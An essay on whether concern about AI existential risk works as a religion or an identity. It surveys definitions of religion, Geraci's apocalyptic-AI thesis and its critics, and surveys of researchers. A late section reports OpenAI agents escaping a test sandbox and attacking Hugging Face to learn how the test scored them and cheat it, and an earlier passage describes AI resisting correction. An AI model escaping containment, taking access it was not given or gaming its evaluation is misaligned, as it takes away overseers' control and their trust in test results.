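# Is concern about AI existential risk a religion or an identity?

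## The concern, the people who hold it, and what "religion" and "identity" mean

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Those who worry about it mostly have in mind superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The worry took shape around 2000 among a small circle of programmers and writers, and has since spread to academics, campaigners and the heads of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Critics have long compared it to a religion. Some people who share the worry complain instead that too many of their colleagues have made it part of their identity. Both claims are hard to assess because "religion" and "identity" can each mean several things.

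### The concern in brief

Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing their goals line by line, and no one has a reliable way to check what goals result. A system can be good at reaching its goals without having goals that humans would like. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system more capable than people might gather power and resist correction whatever its goal, a tendency called instrumental convergence. People would then die or lose control of their future as a side effect, even if the system bore them no malice.

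Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the most pessimistic version of the concern in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review, *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou refuses to dismiss them, but he thinks they move too quickly from the claim that an AI would seek power to the claim that it would seek as much power as possible. He argues that wanting to cross the street gives him no reason to conquer the city, even if owning the city would make crossing slightly easier.

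People who hold the concern differ widely in their p(doom), the probability they put on AI leading to existential catastrophe. Konstantinou reports 99.5 percent for Yudkowsky and above 95 percent for Soares. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speaks of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is not quite the same event. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says only that the chance is above zero and probably not negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which Amodei and Hassabis are doing. A theory of "the believers" that fits one pair may not fit the other.

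### Who has held it

Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the Singularity, a term popularised by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge for the moment when technology changes too fast for humans to follow. In 1998 he declared that his "first allegiance" was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring it about by building a superintelligence. He later decided that a superintelligence without the right values would kill everyone by default, and his institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began warning of that danger.

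He also co-founded LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the ways it goes wrong. The people around the forum call themselves the rationalist community, and concern about AI took hold early among them. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, overlapped with that community and became a major backer of work on AI risk.

The AI laboratories have roots in the same circle. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. Legg and his co-founder Hassabis spoke at Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the financier Peter Thiel at a cocktail party. Thiel put $2.25 million into DeepMind and was, by Konstantinou's account, its first major investor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once quipped that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed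 up artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that equals people at most economically valuable work.

The concern reached a wider public after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Two months later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, a campaign group formed the same year, held street protests to demand a halt. Pew polling cited by Konstantinou finds that American adults are more likely than experts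 to be more concerned than excited about AI. That is weak evidence that they fear extinction, since someone worried about her job would give the same answer.

The March letter also drew criticism from researchers who study harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about who gets a job or a loan. Bristow and colleagues describe a quarrel between two stereotyped camps, which they label Ethics and Alignment, but say the stereotypes are a poor guide to what people think. They list "pseudo-religious" among the pejoratives that the Alignment camp complains of receiving instead of arguments. They suggest that one root of the quarrel is a disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control.

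### What counts as a religion

Scholars of religion have no agreed definition of their subject. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion* warns that the choice of definition can settle the answer before anyone has looked at the facts. Definitions are either substantive, based on what people believe in, such as gods or a supernatural order, or functional, based on what the beliefs and practices do for people.

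In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings", which became the classic substantive definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, this was generous for its day, because many Europeans still said that some peoples were too primitive to have a religion. Later scholars widened the definition to include belief in impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao, so that non-theistic forms of Buddhism would count as religions.

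The concern about AI is not a religion by Tylor's test, because a superintelligence would be a machine in a data centre. It might count as one under a definition based on the "superhuman", a word some scholars prefer to "supernatural", since a superintelligence would be superhuman. But the philosopher Kevin Schilbrack uses a narrower term, "superempirical", for things that are neither empirical themselves nor the product of anything empirical. He wanted to include Allah and the Dao and leave out nations and economies, and his term also excludes anything engineers build.

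The answer changes under a functional definition. The sociologist Émile Durkheim (1912) defined religion by the practices that unite people in a single moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich (1957) by whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. Tillich's definition covers a researcher who has chosen her city, job, friends and donations with the danger from AI in mind, but not a professor who signed the 2023 statement and went back to his lectures. The rationalist community might count as a moral community in Durkheim's sense, though 30,000 people who signed an online letter surely do not.

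If uniting people is enough to make something a religion, then football and nationalism are religions. Supporters of a football club gather at set times, sing, wear the colours, pass their loyalty on to their children and feel obligations to one another. Scholars have argued on functional grounds that Marxism, capitalism, nationalism and celebrity fandom are religions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one author who could count white supremacy and another who could count anti-racism. Durkheim also required the beliefs and practices to concern sacred things, which the group sets apart and surrounds with prohibitions. But a supporter may call the pitch sacred, and it is not obvious how to find out whether he means it.

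Edward Bailey, a scholar who favours the inclusive use of "religious", denies that it empties the word of meaning. He argues that anything may be religious, which does not imply that everything is. That is a fair reply, but simply calling concern over AI a religion in this sense is little more informative than calling support for Arsenal football club one.

Clifford Geertz's *Religion as a Cultural System* defines a religion as a system of symbols that gives people powerful and lasting moods and motivations through a picture of the general order of existence, one that seems so factual that the moods look like the only realistic response. The definition requires both the moods and the picture. Geertz allows that a man can be "religious" about golf, but only if he sees some transcendent truth in it; passion and a regular Sunday game are not enough. A forecast that a certain technology may kill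 everyone doesn't meet the definition, because it concerns one danger rather than the general order of existence. The definition is harder to apply to some people who make this forecast and also have a larger picture, in which intelligence spreads from Earth to fill the galaxy, as the young Yudkowsky hoped, and whether that happens depends on AI.

Scholars can also define religion by counting how many of its typical features a group has, without requiring any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with five features: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits that participants expect from taking part, and participants who see themselves as a distinct community. A group with three of the five is a borderline religion, and a group with two is a near miss. The circles most devoted to AI risk have ethical norms and see themselves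 as a distinct community, but they have no superempirical beings and little that resembles worship. The result therefore depends on whether participants expect benefits from taking part. One could argue either way, since campaigners hope to save everyone, including themselves. A scholar who requires belief in superempirical beings or powers would conclude that these circles are not a religion.

People who find the evidence mixed often settle on "quasi-religion", a term with a narrower meaning in sociology than in conversation. Robbins explains in *Quasi-Religions* that Arthur Greil developed it for groups that deal with the sacred but don't quite fit the everyday American idea of religion, such as Alcoholics Anonymous, spiritualists and holistic health groups. Many of these groups would meet a standard sociological definition of religion, but their members or neighbours hesitate to call them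 religious. Concern about AI, by contrast, seems to involve plenty of commitment but no clear object of reverence. "Para-religion" looks like the better fit. According to the dictionary entry *para-religion*, Greil and Robbins used this separate term for phenomena that involve expressions of ultimate concern.

Greil and David Rudy also argued that all organisations that try to change people share certain features, whether or not they are religious. A workshop on clear thinking may remind a visitor of a revival meeting only because both try to change people.

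### Believing, caring, and being a believer

A social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. The idea goes back to *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, by the psychologists Tajfel and Turner (1979). *Social identity theory* (Rodriguez, 2024) distinguishes it from personal identity, which consists of a person's own traits and achievements, and adds that people want to think well of the self that the two make up. Much of the evidence comes from the minimal group studies, in which experimenters sorted strangers into groups on trivial grounds. Participants favoured their own group even though the groups had no history of conflict. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, being able to think of themselves as "we" was enough. A shared conviction that the world is in danger gives people a much stronger basis for thinking that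 way than the trivial grounds used in these studies.

*Identity*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines a person's identity more simply, as the set of "I am ___" statements they would make. Its contributors think that wanting to keep such a statement true can stop people from changing their minds, but that some identities may help people reason well. The page refers readers to an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who advises people to keep their identities small.

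Believing a claim, caring about it, and making it part of one's identity are different things. Suppose three people believe that AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction. An engineer ticks the box on a survey and thinks no more about it. A civil servant cares about the danger, so she moves to a department that regulates AI, follows the evidence and sleeps badly, but she would be delighted to learn that she was wrong. An activist also cares, and he has built his life on the belief, so his friends, his salary, his standing and the way he introduces himself all depend on the danger being real. The civil servant and the activist look much alike from outside, but he has more to lose if a good counter-argument persuades him. The same distinction applies to sceptics. A commentator famous for never falling for AI hype has a reputation that depends on the danger being imaginary.

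Christian theologians long ago divided faith along similar lines, into *fides* (assent to a proposition), *fiducia* (trust) and *fidelitas* (loyalty to a path of action). None of these is unique to religion. The anthropologist Melford Spiro held that every human institution involves a belief system, a value system and an action system. A trade union, for example, has all three.

### Four claims inside one charge

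Someone who calls the concern about AI a religion may be making any of four claims, and often makes several in one breath.

The claim of *descent* is that the ideas developed historically from religious ones, for example that the Singularity is a reworking of the Christian end of the world. Historians of ideas would have to settle this by showing who took what from whom. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, two prominent critics, make the same kind of argument about eugenics, which they find at the root of a group of futurist movements that includes rationalism and effective altruism. But an idea's origin can be weak evidence of how people use it now. The seven-day week has a religious history, but people can plan their work by it without practicing a religion.

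The claim of *form* is that the ideas resemble religious ones, whatever their origin: a decisive event is near, a being of godlike power is involved, a few people see it coming, and perhaps paradise follows. Konstantinou reports one such charge, from the writer Adam Becker, that "doomers" (a label, often hostile, for people who think AI catastrophe likely) and AI utopians hold the same faith, except that doomers expect catastrophe and utopians expect paradise. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has developed the comparison with apocalyptic belief at length. The evidence for this claim comes from texts and speeches. However, a non-religious warning, such as an astronomer's about an approaching comet, would share some of the same features.

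The claim of *function* is that the concern fills the role of religion in people's lives by giving them meaning, company and a moral order. This claim draws on Durkheim's and Tillich's approaches to religion, and testing it requires studying how people who hold the concern live. It can be true of some of them and not others. Football can fill the same role for its supporters, though they have no doctrine about the end of the world.

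The claim about *manner of holding* is that people hold the belief as they would a religious creed, as an expression of loyalty that evidence does little to change. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen draws roughly this distinction between factual belief and religious credence. The test is how people respond to contrary evidence, and a belief can fail it without having religious ancestry or apocalyptic content, as some people's beliefs about diet do. Yudkowsky's change of mind is a small piece of evidence against this claim in his own case, because he gave up the position to which he was first committed. It does not weaken the claim of form, because the machine he now fears is as powerful as the one he used to hope for.

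## The case that the concern has the form of a religion

The scholarly version of this case began with Robert Geraci's study of two optimists, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both expected intelligent machines to make people immortal. Geraci argued that their popular books have the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the belief that the present world will soon end in a decisive event and give way to a transformed one. Critics have since applied the comparison to people who expect AI to kill everyone, but it fits them less well.

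### Geraci's four steps

In ancient apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation, good people suffer because evil prevails, but God will soon defeat it and set up a perfect kingdom where the righteous will live for ever in glorified bodies. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, drew three elements from these texts: people feel alienated from the world, they long for a heavenly one, and they must be transformed to live in it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, added a divided universe as the first of four steps.

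Moravec and Kurzweil divide the universe into mind and body rather than good and evil. They value the mind and see the body as a hindrance to it. The body is a source of alienation in this view, because a biological brain learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes Moravec's view that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of personal death.

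The new world arrives with the Singularity, when machine intelligence surpasses ours. Kurzweil thinks a "Law of Accelerating Returns" guarantees this, because orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. In his account, the law makes the new world inevitable, as God's plan does in Revelation. Intelligent machines then spread through space and turn the cosmos into an enormous thinking computer. Moravec calls this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil describes the universe as "waking up". Geraci also finds two stages in the story. Technology first produces a paradise on Earth and later eliminates biological life, much as Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem.

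In the last step, people get their purified bodies by uploading their minds into machines. A mind that runs as software can copy itself and never has to die. With enough computing power, the uploaded minds could simulate the dead so closely that Moravec and Kurzweil count this as bringing them back to life.

This is a close match, and the resurrection of the dead is the strongest sign of it, because there is no need to include one in a forecast about computers. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. The match isn't perfect for every author in the genre. Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci also includes, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Most of these writers also reject the God of the Bible. Many transhumanists, who want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment,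 according to an essay on the Oxford Martin School site.

Geraci thinks this vision of AI both resembles pervasive Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world and came from them. As evidence of that origin, he points to Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in man-made things, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. So a different religious background seems to go with a different story about robots. But Japan and America differ in many other ways, and Moravec and Kurzweil could also have drawn on science fiction.

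### How much carries over to those who expect extinction

Very little of this scheme fits the warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument requires that a machine can out-think people, but not that minds are better off without bodies. They want the present world to continue, so they are not estranged from it in Moravec's sense. They don't consider the machine they fear evil, and they predict no kingdom or new bodies after the end.

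In an extract from a later book, which ThePrint published, Geraci says that Hollywood films labelled "apocalyptic" are more correctly "eschatological", since they show the end of times without the start of new ones. By that standard, Kurzweil is apocalyptic but a person who simply expects extinction is not. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, similarly says in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* that an apocalypse in the ancient world was good news for the people waiting for it.

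Many people who expect extinction by default also hope for something like paradise if we avoid it. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) notes that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. According to a Religion News Service article, religious and AI apocalypses both tend to have an "if" clause, with some of us spared if we are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values.

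The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a hope of this kind into an influential definition of the risk. According to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), Bostrom's 2002 essay counts it as an existential failure if humanity never reaches technological maturity or never spreads beyond Earth. On this reading, people who lived contentedly on one planet until the Sun burned out would have suffered a catastrophe. That judgement requires a fairly definite promised land in mind. But Bostrom's essay also covers extinction, which a person can fear without caring whether humanity ever settles the galaxy.

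So Geraci's analysis applies to only some of the people who worry about AI. It doesn't apply to a mother who fears that AI will kill her children. Someone who mainly mourns the trillions of happy digital people who will never exist shares Kurzweil's vision of a new world and purified bodies, and disagrees with him mostly about whether it will come true.

Critics who miss this distinction can describe a set of beliefs that nobody holds. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, fits "AI doomers" to a template with six stages: a corrupted present, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and utopia. But the prophecy that AI will free us from our mortal bodies and the utopia of eternal digital life both come from the optimists, and only the threat comes from the pessimists. One of Thelot's examples of the threat and the rescue is an approaching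 asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second. Since the template also fits an asteroid film, it can't show that worrying about AI is especially religious.

### Singler's fieldwork

Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* draws on other books and on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and players of the online game Second Life, according to its publisher. The anthropologist Beth Singler instead observed a transhumanist conference in Britain and the forum LessWrong. Geraci and Robinson introduce her 2019 essay as an argument that anxiety underlies both hope and fear about AI.

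A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the two-day conference, which drew some 50 to 60 people at its busiest. One speaker told the audience they had an ethical duty to use technology to phase out suffering, and talk of humanity's future among the stars implied that Earth was disposable. Singler calls this outlook existential hope, but she thinks anxiety drives it, because people who long for new bodies are unhappy with the ones they have. When she suggested to a group of newcomers that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk about a deity, they strongly denied it.

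LessWrong is her example of existential despair. She mostly read the forum without taking part, and her main evidence is a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, after the user who posted it in 2010. Roko imagined a future superintelligence, devoted to human welfare, that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them forever. Yudkowsky banned further discussion, saying the post had caused psychological damage to some readers. Other users said they had heard the same idea at Sunday school.

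The Basilisk may well be the most religious idea the forum has produced. It is an imagined AI that watches people, judges them by whether they worked to bring it about, and punishes them. But it is unrepresentative of the concern about extinction, because the machine Yudkowsky warns about would be indifferent to what anyone believed. One notorious post also isn't enough to show how common despair was among thousands of users. People feel anxiety about both real and imaginary dangers, so finding it at the root of the two outlooks doesn't make either religious.

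### Ali's criticism of Geraci

Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that there are apocalypticists in AI but thinks Geraci leaves out race. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who is included in "our". He also criticizes Geraci for ignoring Islam's role as the enemy in Christian visions of the end of the world. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk whom several historians consider a forerunner of modern apocalyptic thought, identified Saladin as an Antichrist figure, but Geraci discusses neither Joachim nor the identity of the Antichrist.

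Ali goes further and suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, possibly a merely rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance. He uses the term "White Crisis" for periods when challenges to that dominance make white people feel threatened. He also sees the old line between human and subhuman redrawn in transhumanism as a line between transhuman and human.

The smaller criticism is fair, since a history of the Western apocalypse should include the people it was aimed at. The larger claim has little support. Ali points out that the community is mostly white, male and Western, but so are many communities with no interest in the end of the world. He says White Crisis contributes to transhumanism rather than causing it, which makes the claim hard to test. The claim also fits transhumanism, in which some people may become more than human, better than it fits a warning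 that everyone will die.

Thelot raises the same worry in terms of class. If salvation means uploading your mind or leaving the planet, it will go to those who can afford it. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, but it has less force against campaigners who want nobody to build the machine.

### Becker's book and Ćirković's reply

The science journalist Adam Becker brought the charge to a wide audience with his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). The publisher presents it mainly as an attack on oligarchic power. According to the publisher, technology billionaires have decided that the only good future has trillions of people living in space, functionally immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of the book, lists three principles of what Becker calls the "ideology of technological salvation": all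 human problems reduce to problems of technology, solving them will be immensely profitable, and technology will let people transcend human limits. Truthdig titled its review *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, replacing "ideology" with "religion". The religious charge depends on the third principle, since someone could hold the first two without seeming religious.

Yudkowsky and Soares only partly fit the faith that Becker thinks doomers and utopians share. The worldwide ban they want conflicts with its first two principles, because it is a political solution and would cost the companies a fortune. The third principle does fit Yudkowsky's hopes for the long run. But he and Kurzweil might agree about what a good future looks like and still disagree completely about what happens if someone builds superintelligence next year.

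Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replied to Becker from the transhumanist side in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He argues that no future of any kind is possible unless humanity manages the risks of extinction, so it makes no sense to attack the people who study them. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. He doesn't directly address the comparison with religion.

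The first argument defends the study of extinction in general, but it can't show that AI is an extinction risk. The second is weaker than it looks. If Becker's main concern is the power and money that billionaires gather in pursuit of superintelligence, he can consistently want limits on a project he expects to fail.

Ćirković also disagrees with Yudkowsky. In a passage that cites the 2025 book, he calls the idea that AI will exterminate us "unsupported nonsense and potentially very dangerous crying wolf". He says new forms of life need not wipe out older ones, just as bacteria did not vanish when more complex cells evolved. He shares most of the hopes that Becker mocks but none of the fear. Someone else may have the fear without the hopes, so what Becker treats as a single faith is at least two separate beliefs.

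Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, also treats scholars of existential risk as part of a techno-utopian complex, though he grants that the field is not monolithic. He borrows a test for religious overtones. In stories about advanced AI, he says, we can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. The test works well on a sentence such as "superintelligence will end death and suffering", but it fails on "developers train AI systems on data and cannot check what goals result", because deities aren't trained on data. The test therefore measures whether a sentence includes a mechanism. A lot of writing about AI doesn't include one, and Grba is right to complain about it.

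### The features compared with a control

A list of resemblances to religion means little without a control, such as concern about nuclear war or asteroid impact. Either could end humanity, but few people would call concern about them religious. The table compares these concerns with the views of Kurzweil and of Yudkowsky and Soares on six features that critics often mention.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares | Nuclear war | Asteroid impact |
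|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent end | Yes, around 2045 | Yes, once someone builds superintelligence, but with no fixed date | Possible on any day | Rarely, and astronomers can calculate the date |
| A few who know | Readers of the exponential curves | A small circle at first | Physicists at first | Astronomers |
| Prophets | Kurzweil, Moravec | Yudkowsky | Einstein, Russell | Nobody famous |
| Central texts | *The Singularity Is Near* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The Russell–Einstein Manifesto | None |
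| Salvation | Immortality, and the return of the dead | Survival, and in Yudkowsky's hopes immortality later | Survival, and a "new Paradise" | Survival |
| Moral summons | Weak, since progress is inevitable | Stop building it | Give up war | Pay for telescopes |

Concern about nuclear war also has many features of a religion. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. It told readers to remember their humanity and presented a choice between a new paradise and universal death. Few people conclude that fear of nuclear war is a religion, even though it has great men, a solemn text, a choice between two fates and a call to change one's life.

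The asteroid column has fewer entries, partly because the evidence is so good. In February 2025 NASA briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent, then cut it to almost nothing within a week as new observations came in. The asteroid could have destroyed a city but not the human species, though astronomers would follow the same procedure for a larger one. People can rely on these observations instead of a prophet. There is also little room for moral appeals, because people don't create the danger.

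Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a third comparison, the "coal question", which was the idea that industrial civilisation would end when coal, then the only industrial source of power, ran out. Intellectuals all knew of the idea and occasionally brought it up when coal was expensive, but they never showed much anxiety, and the public hardly noticed. So a claim about the end of civilisation doesn't have to come with prophets and a summons. Those seem to appear when people think the danger is close and that someone could stop it.

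Someone can also seem like a prophet partly because of how other people present them. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), an interview with Soares, introduces him as the man who "didn't move on" after everyone else had gone back to using AI to plan children's birthday parties. An editor could introduce a stubborn epidemiologist in the same way, so this kind of framing is not unique to religion.

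Having a few people who know first is also a weak sign of religion, because every specialist knows something before the public does. How the rest of us can check their claims matters more. A revelation has to be taken on trust, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec cite real technical achievements as evidence for their predictions, as Geraci notes in *Engineering Prophecies*. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise offer arguments that anyone can read and attack. But nuclear physicists could point to Hiroshima, while nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so a reader who can't follow the argument has to decide whom to believe. This gives critics a stronger argument than their complaints about prophets and texts do.

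Two features remain that neither control has. One is the possible reward of immortality, which some worriers hope for and others don't. The other is an agent, since a superintelligence, unlike a bomb or an asteroid, would have goals and might pursue them in ways we couldn't follow. This makes it resemble a god or a demon. Singler describes AI anxiety as a reaction to "mind out of place", meaning a mind where we don't expect one. But anyone who claims that a machine could become more intelligent than people has to talk about such a mind, whether or not the claim is true.

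The table also shows that neither camp alone has both a religion's promise of heaven and its commandments. Kurzweil promises a great deal but asks almost nothing of people, because he thinks progress will happen anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a great deal, mainly so that we won't die.

### The same test for enthusiasts

Anthony Levandowski, an AI enthusiast and engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded the most openly religious project in AI, a church called Way of the Future, which became public knowledge in 2017. In filings with the US tax authority, the church gave its purpose as the realisation, acceptance and worship of a godhead based on AI. It would count as a religion even under a strict definition that requires worship. However, the church never became significant. Levandowski had closed it by early 2021 and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. It is very little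 evidence about anyone other than him.

Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, is a more important case. In June 2023 he wrote that the movement worried about AI risk had the marks of a millenarian cult. Four months later he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which repeatedly begins sentences with "We believe" and then lists enemies and patron saints. Its moral demand is as stern as any in Yudkowsky's writing, because Andreessen holds that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. But he also denies being a utopian and sets no date for the end of the present order, so his view lacks an apocalypse.

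Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI built as fast as possible, is closer to Moravec. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In its early statements, the movement claimed that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture more energy, urged people to follow this "will of the universe", and professed no special loyalty to biological life. Treating an impersonal cosmic tendency as a guide to how to live looks rather like believing in providence. It is harder to say how seriously the movement's followers mean this, since much of the movement consists of jokes.

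The enthusiasts also promise changes by specific dates. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, discusses Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn compares him to a preacher telling the congregation that the millennium is coming and that they should tithe now. Musk, who sells cars, rockets and AI, also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, so he can be cited as an example of both enthusiasm and concern.

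If both camps show these features, we can't use them to decide which camp is right. Andreessen can't dismiss Yudkowsky for having a prophet and a summons when he has saints and a charge of murder, and Yudkowsky's supporters can't settle the argument by pointing to Levandowski's church. Becker can use the comparison more consistently because he rejects both camps, but he would still need separate reasons for thinking superintelligence won't arrive. Even if it were five years away, we should expect some people to promise heaven, others to warn of the end, and a fair number of both to sound religious.

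## The case that it is an ordinary judgement about risk

People who worry about AI mostly reject the comparison with religion. They say they have assessed a technology, as an engineer assesses a dam, and found that it could fail in a way nobody would survive. Their argument rests on a few premises, some of which researchers can test now.

### The argument as premises

1. AI systems may come to exceed people in nearly every field. (Partly testable: researchers can measure progress, but not where it will stop.)
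2. Developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they want, or check which goals it has. (Testable on today's systems, though a stronger system might behave differently.)
3. A system that exceeds people and has the wrong goals could kill them or take control for good. (Testable only in small pieces, because a full test would be the catastrophe.)
4. Somebody will build such a system before anyone has solved the problem of its goals. (Partly testable, by watching what companies and governments do.)

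People who hold this view often leave out the claim about timing, although the risk would not be urgent without it. Unstated premises are common on every side of the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that 76 percent rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated.

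Small differences over the premises produce large differences in p(doom). Someone who gives each of the four premises a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of this kind of catastrophe at about 13 percent. Someone who gives each of them 90 percent should put it at about 66 percent, and neither estimate depends on a view about paradise or uploaded minds.

It is hard to extrapolate from AI's visible progress. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that a program called the Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes to itself, including ones that make it better at changing itself. He adds that such results don't by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. That is a good objection to expecting an overnight intelligence explosion. But the premise is only that AI may come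 to exceed people, and that could also happen through slow progress.

Experts disagree sharply about the danger. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a more pessimistic computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He says people would get no second chance if they failed. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's views and found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

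The same pattern held across the podcast's guests. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, while values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companionship. So in content, at least, the dispute over extinction is about risk. But the study can't show why anyone holds a view. A guest who believed in AI doom out of loyalty to his friends could still defend it with forecasts.

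### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them so that they could outwit it.

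The attack supports the premise about goals, because OpenAI wanted its agents to take the test and they instead broke into another company to cheat on it. It also offers slight support for the premise about danger, because the agents pursued a narrow goal by taking access that nobody had given them, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts.

But an agent can be good at hacking and poor at much else, so the attack doesn't show that AI will exceed people in nearly every field. It also doesn't show that agents would try to hold on to power, or that people couldn't stop them. LeCun could fairly say that people noticed this failure and can now guard against it. Yampolskiy could reply that people recovered only because these agents weren't capable enough to stop them.

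### What surveys of researchers find

Eminent scientists and the heads of AI companies signed the single-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, but it didn't show how likely they thought extinction was or what less famous researchers believed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* comes from a research project that since 2016 has asked such questions of people who publish at leading AI venues. The project ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

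Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5 percent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

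Most of these people don't look like converts. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. More respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster than wanted AI to slow down, so some presumably saw the danger and still did not want a slowdown. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median member of an audience at Harvard put the risk between 40 and 60 percent before the event began, but people who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to the field.

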